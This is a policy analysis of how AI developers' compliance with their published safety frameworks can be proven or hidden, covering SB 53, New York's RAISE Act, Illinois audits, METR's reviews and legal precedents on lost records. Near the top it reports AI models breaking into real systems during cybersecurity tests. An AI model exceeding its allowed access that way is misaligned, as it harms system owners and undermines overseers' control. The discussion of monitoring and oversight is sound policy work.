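In July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In a follow-up letter, U.S. Rep. Casar's office asked which period, models and kinds of evaluation the search had covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents.

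Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set with internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, and they found the incident in it.

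Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as bad or worse. This result deserves more weight than the July result because Anthropic described what it searched and how, and because the method found the incidents the company already knew about. A developer that tells a court it has "no record" of a departure should have to give the same details.

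### METR's October 2026 review

METR's access to Anthropic's records has varied, and so has the weight of its conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They worked only from the internal version of the August Risk Report, without examining the logs and transcripts behind it, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the company's comments led only to minor changes, which altered no conclusions.

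METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside expert who had read only the public report would therefore probably have rated the monitoring too highly, however careful the analysis. Anthropic had received a similar warning before publication, when it gave an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to check the draft. According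 to The Next Web, the model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that the company had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents. It also found that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating from very low to low, which a log of only the final rating would not have shown.

METR's review is not evidence that Anthropic departed from its framework. METR assessed whether the company's argument about risk was sound, and a developer can keep every promise about monitoring and still have weak monitoring if the promises were modest. The review is also not a statement by Anthropic, so the state would need testimony from a METR researcher or, better, the withheld examples. It could then compare each example with the commitments in the compliance framework at the time.

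Since October, METR has had much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which a prosecutor could use to subpoena specific records without having seen them.

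## Record-keeping that exposes or hides departures

An investigator can read only what a developer wrote down and kept. In the hypothetical hacking-test case, a dated decision log and a dated record of a safeguard test would prove the departure. SB 53 did not require the developer to make or keep either record.

### What the laws require developers to keep

SB 53's main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which has only one rule on keeping records. A developer that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer that mentions a biological-weapons test in its system card but redacts the score must therefore keep the score, but if it leaves the test out of the card, SB 53 does not stop it from deleting the results. The section also does not require a developer to keep old versions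 of its framework or a record of who approved a release.

New York nearly adopted a much stricter rule. In the version the governor first signed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to keep every dated version of their safety protocol and, when reasonably possible, to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. Both duties lasted while the model was in use and for five years afterward. The state could have proved a violation by showing that the developer had no record of a promised test, without having to prove that nobody ran it.

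Neither duty survived the amendment that became law in March 2026, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which repeals the first version. The new text includes California's five-year retention rule for redacted information but has no rule on test records. The governor had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The new office in the Department of Financial Services may add reporting and publication requirements, but the act's examples do not include retention, so a developer might challenge a rule requiring it to keep test records.

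Some commentators have confused different versions of New York's RAISE Act. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the Act's duties and gives July 2027 as its starting date, but the enacted text requires no audits and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Annual audits appear only in the version introduced in March 2025 (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), and lawmakers removed them before the governor signed it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold for a catastrophe as 100 people, which comes from the repealed text. The threshold is now more than 50, as in California.

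The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires more record-keeping from developers that sign it. They must keep descriptions of their evaluations, results and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and keep track of their key decisions about risk. At least once a year, they must assess whether they have followed their own framework, list any failures with the reasons, and send the assessment to the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. If either company recorded a departure in such an assessment, California would have to check that the departure was from the same framework the company published for SB 53.

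| | Test records | Old framework versions | Yearly compliance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No duty | Redacted passages only | None |
| RAISE Act as introduced | Detailed enough to repeat the test | Yes, with dates | Independent audit |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Detailed enough to repeat the test | Yes, with dates | None |
| RAISE Act as amended, from 2027 | No duty | Redacted passages only | None |
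| Illinois, from 2028 | No duty | Redacted passages only | Independent audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Descriptions and results, for ten years | Changelog with version numbers and dates | Self-assessment sent to the AI Office |

### Drug factories and gas pipelines

US drug manufacturers must also follow their own written procedures. Under Part 211 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, they must document each production step as it happens, and record and justify any deviation. The batch record identifies who performed and checked each significant step. A quality unit reviews the records before the batch goes on sale and must investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if the batch has already shipped. If a manufacturer skips a step and writes nothing down, it breaks two rules, and an inspector can detect the second violation from the blank entry in the record.

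Drug law treats a medicine made in breach of these rules as "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with the pills, much as SB 53 penalises a skipped test on a harmless model. But drug manufacturers have a way to handle justified deviations, while SB 53 makes no allowance for them. A developer that runs a test one day late and records a good reason has still failed to comply, unless its framework allows exceptions. The framework could let a named officer replace a test after recording the reason, but its promise to run tests would be worthless if the officer could waive any test for any reason.

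A drug factory repeats the same process thousands of times, so its procedures can be far more exact than those for testing a new AI model. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also enter the factory and examine its records without filing a lawsuit. SB 53 gives California no such power over AI developers.

Federal rules likewise require gas pipeline operators to prepare and follow a manual of written procedures, and to keep the records needed to administer it. A criminal case against the California utility PG&E shows how a company can hide which procedure it was following. After a PG&E pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people, the company gave federal investigators its policy on inspecting pipes that might have manufacturing flaws. Under this policy, such a pipe became a priority only if its pressure had exceeded the permitted maximum by more than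 10%, a laxer standard than federal rules allowed. PG&E later tried to withdraw the document, calling it an unapproved draft sent by mistake. Prosecutors said the company had followed the draft from 2009 to 2011.

In 2016 a jury convicted PG&E of five pipeline safety violations and of obstructing the federal investigation into the 2010 San Bruno explosion. Prosecutors said the company had told investigators that a policy its staff followed was only an unapproved draft. The safety convictions concerned federal standards, not PG&E's own manual. But an AI developer's staff could also work from an internal draft that differs from the published framework, so an investigator should compare both documents with what staff actually did.

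### Practices that expose a departure

A developer that wants to check its own compliance can start by recording three dates for each version of its framework: when the company approved it, when staff began to follow it and when the public could read it. If a developer drops a test on 1 March, releases a model and then publishes the change on 25 March, those dates would leave much less room to argue about whether the release complied with the framework.

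A team can prove that it wrote a test plan before seeing the results by recording the tasks, the number of attempts and the pass mark in a file, hashing the file, and sending the hash to someone outside the company. The recipient learns nothing about the questions but can later confirm that the plan is the original. If the plan lists 100 tasks and the results cover 88, the developer has to explain the other 12. Staff may have good reasons to change a plan halfway through, but they should do so in a dated note and leave the original unchanged.

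Hashes can also protect a log. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before it, so anyone who changes an entry also has to rewrite every later one. Someone with full control of the system could still do that, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. To catch deleted test runs, the system can number each run when it starts, before anyone knows the score. If the log skips from run 15 to run 17, an investigator will ask about run 16. None of this prevents staff from making a false entry or running a test outside the system.

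AI developers could easily copy the drug industry's record of deviations. For each missed step, staff would record the rule, what they did instead, the reason, who agreed to it and when. Anthropic's 2024 list of four lapses was similar, but the company published it after a year under its policy. A register that staff fill in at the time would also reveal patterns. One late test may be an accident, but late tests on five releases in a row, all with the same excuse, would suggest that the company no longer treats the deadline as binding.

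The register and the approval record should each name a person. An entry that reads "approved by leadership" gives the state nobody to question. If the entry names the head of safety, gives the time and lists the results she had seen, the state can ask her under oath why she approved the release. She may also read those results more carefully if she knows her name will be on the record.

### Practices that hide one

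Most practices that hide a departure also have innocent uses, so a court would want to know why the company adopted them. If a safety committee decides by phone to release a model without a promised test, the only evidence may be the memories of the people on the call. Executives often settle urgent matters by phone, but a company that keeps minutes of every approval except the awkward ones will find that pattern hard to explain. Disappearing messages have the same effect, because a chat about a skipped test can delete itself after a day without anyone deciding to destroy evidence.

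A company can also send routine safety reviews through its lawyers and claim that the reviews are privileged. Even if the claim is weak, the state may spend months contesting it.

An average can hide a dangerous result even when every figure in a document is accurate. Suppose a model solves 62% of a set of hacking tasks with good software tools and 34% without them. The average is 48%, just below a 50% threshold, but a capable attacker would use the tools. The FDA's guidance on failed drug tests warns that averages hide variability among individual results. It also criticizes "testing into compliance", or repeating a test until the product passes. An investigator should therefore ask for the result of every run and setting, along with any instructions to combine them.

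A vague promise makes a departure hard to prove, whatever records exist. The first draft of the RAISE Act would have required protocols specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Lawmakers dropped that wording too, and the final text requires only a description "in detail".

A developer can also amend its framework just before a release that would violate it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, points out that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. SB 53 does not require the published justification to be good. But if internal messages show that the company changed the policy to escape a bad test result and gave the public another reason, the state could consider a claim for a misleading statement.

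### When a record is missing

If the state subpoenas the records of the promised biological-weapons test and the developer has none, what the state can infer depends on why the records are missing.

SB 53 does not penalise a developer merely for failing to make a record, unless the developer promised one in its framework, as OpenAI does for the justification of an accepted risk. A missing record can still be evidence that nobody ran the test. Section 1272 of California's Evidence Code lets a party use a missing entry this way if the business regularly recorded and preserved all such events, and its records are reliable enough that a missing entry indicates the event did not happen. If a developer logged 40 evaluations in full and has no trace of the 41st, it probably did not run the 41st. A developer that logs its tests haphazardly can plausibly reply that a missing entry does not show that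 a test was skipped.

The developer might instead offer weak evidence that the test took place, such as an executive's memory of it. Under section 412 of the Evidence Code, a judge or jury should distrust weaker evidence from a party that could have produced something stronger. The section would apply if the developer had the raw outputs on its servers and chose not to produce them, but not if the outputs had never existed. Even where it applies, it only weakens the executive's testimony, and the state still has to prove that the test did not happen.

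Companies also delete records routinely, to save money or to limit what a hacker could steal. Section 2023.030 of California's Code of Civil Procedure generally protects them from sanctions for losing electronic records through the routine, good-faith operation of a system. That protection does not cover a company that already had a duty to preserve the records. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a school's system had automatically erased video related to an alleged sexual assault on a student. The California Court of Appeal held that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, meaning probable rather than merely possible.

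In the biological-weapons example, suppose the developer's chat system deletes messages after 30 days, so those from the day before the 10 March release disappear on 8 April. If the Attorney General's first letter arrives in May, the developer has a good defence for deleting them, unless a lawsuit was already probable when they were deleted. An engineer's internal report of the missing test might not make a lawsuit probable, but a journalist's detailed questions about it, followed by a call to outside lawyers, might. OpenAI has no such defence for any record of the Hugging Face hack that it deleted after the 15 attorneys general told it in August to preserve everything.

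A developer that destroys records after the duty to preserve them arises is in a much worse position. Section 413 of California's Evidence Code allows a judge or jury to consider a party's "willful suppression of evidence" when deciding what to infer against it. The state's standard jury instruction allows jurors who find that a party intentionally destroyed evidence to conclude that the evidence would have been unfavourable to that party. The court can also impose discovery sanctions, such as treating the disputed fact as established or even deciding the case against the party. Knowingly destroying evidence to keep it out of a trial or official investigation is a crime.

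During an antitrust case in federal court in California over its app store, Google let employees decide whether to keep chats that would otherwise be deleted after 24 hours. Judge James Donato found in 2023 that the company had intended to keep chats out of the litigation. He told the jury it could infer that the lost messages were unfavourable to Google, which then lost the trial.

The inference under Section 413 is optional, and carelessness does not count as willful suppression. The section also concerns inferences from "the evidence or facts in the case", so the state needs some other evidence against the developer. It should at least show that a relevant record existed and what it was about. For example, a deleted chat is suggestive if the state can show that it was between two engineers on the biological-weapons team on 9 March, but not if the employees are unknown.

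The state also cannot sue separately over the destruction. In *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998), a hospital had lost records of a birth in which the child suffered brain damage. The California Supreme Court refused to let people sue an opponent for intentionally destroying evidence, partly because nobody can know what the evidence would have shown and because courts already have other remedies, including the inference under section 413.

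### SEC v. SolarWinds

When candid internal records survive, they can contradict what a company has told the public. SolarWinds, a Texas software company, described its access controls, password rules and other security practices in a Security Statement on its website. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russia later hid malicious code in the company's software updates. In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors.

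The SEC relied heavily on SolarWinds' own assessments. According to the complaint, Brown wrote in a 2018 presentation that the current state of security left the company "in a very vulnerable state for our critical assets". A 2019 presentation described access to critical systems and data as "inappropriate".

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He considered the company's press releases and blog posts too general to support a fraud claim, and he rejected the SEC's theory that the law on internal accounting controls also covers cybersecurity. But he allowed the fraud claim about the Security Statement to continue, because the SEC had adequately alleged that the passages on access controls and passwords were misleading. At that stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, before any court had decided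 whether the Security Statement was false, and it cannot bring the same claims again. It said that it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

The 2024 ruling is still a useful guide for a claim that a developer lied about following its framework. In the claim that survived, the SEC compared specific public statements with internal records on the same subjects. An AI developer's internal slide that says "our testing is weak" would not prove that the developer skipped a particular test. The slide would have to concern the test, the model and the period that the public statement covered. California would have an easier task than the SEC in one respect, because the SEC had to show that SolarWinds acted knowingly or recklessly, while under SB 53 it would be up to the developer to argue that it made the statement reasonably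 and in good faith.

### Do candid records punish honest firms?

The SolarWinds case made many security professionals fear that staff would stop writing down problems if a regulator could later quote them. The same concern applies to decision logs and registers of deviations. The state gets a list of violations from a developer that records every lapse, but has to look for witnesses if the developer records nothing. Section 1272 makes this imbalance worse, because a missing entry is stronger evidence when the company keeps careful records.

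The objection holds for SB 53. The act does not require a register, reduce penalties for developers that report their own departures, or penalize failure to keep test records. A court could treat an honest report as a sign that the violation was less severe, or the Attorney General could decide not to sue, but a developer cannot rely on either.

Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty for a departure is $1 million and that a candid log makes it certain. Without a log, the state has only a 20% chance of proving the departure, so the expected penalty is $200,000, and a developer that cares only about money will keep no log. Adding a certain $800,000 penalty for the missing record would remove that incentive, because the expected total would be $1 million with or without a log. If self-reporting halved the penalty for the departure to $500,000, a $300,000 penalty for the missing record would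 be enough. Penalties for missing records work only if somebody regularly asks to see the records, since otherwise a missing one may go unnoticed.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy rewards self-reporting. A company can avoid the punitive part of a penalty if it finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it, generally within 21 days, and corrects it promptly. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm. A similar policy for AI developers would need the same limits, or a developer could skip a test before every release and avoid punishment by reporting it afterwards. It would also need a penalty to reduce. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor first signed set a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation of its duties, including the duty to keep test records.

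### Independent audits

Neither incentive works well unless someone outside the company can check the records. ARI argues that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI expects the state to act only in "fairly egregious cases". It also quotes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, the basis for SB 53's approach, as calling independent verification necessary.

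In their report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors defend SB 53 as a first step. They argue that AI changes so fast that premature rules could entrench bad policy, and that the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for better rules later. They also accept that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

This is a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure, but it does not answer ARI's point about enforcement. A law that produces evidence about AI risk may produce very little about whether a company kept its promises. The disputes over OpenAI's releases fit ARI's description so far, since they began with a watchdog's reading of public documents and with a hack that the company itself disclosed.

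As a remedy, California's legislators considered requiring yearly audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, but they dropped the requirement from SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had set the audits to start in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. That version of the bill would also have made developers publish their reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk and how they reached the decision, which would in effect have shown the public part of the decision log.

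The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

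The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, which include following the framework, and explain the reason for it. It must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. The report comes close to a register of deviations written by an outsider. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

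The audits will have weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes or copies. The auditor has to judge whether the developer "substantially complied", so the report may leave out small departures. Even the Attorney General is entitled only to a redacted copy on request. Illinois does not require developers to keep test records, so an auditor who arrives in 2028 may find none to check. But the auditor can report missing records as a weakness in the developer's internal controls, and a developer that expects such a finding every year has a reason to keep records.

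The reports could also help other states. If a developer uses the same framework in Illinois and California, a material deviation that an auditor finds in Illinois may also violate SB 53. California's Attorney General could then subpoena the full report and ask for the records the auditor saw.
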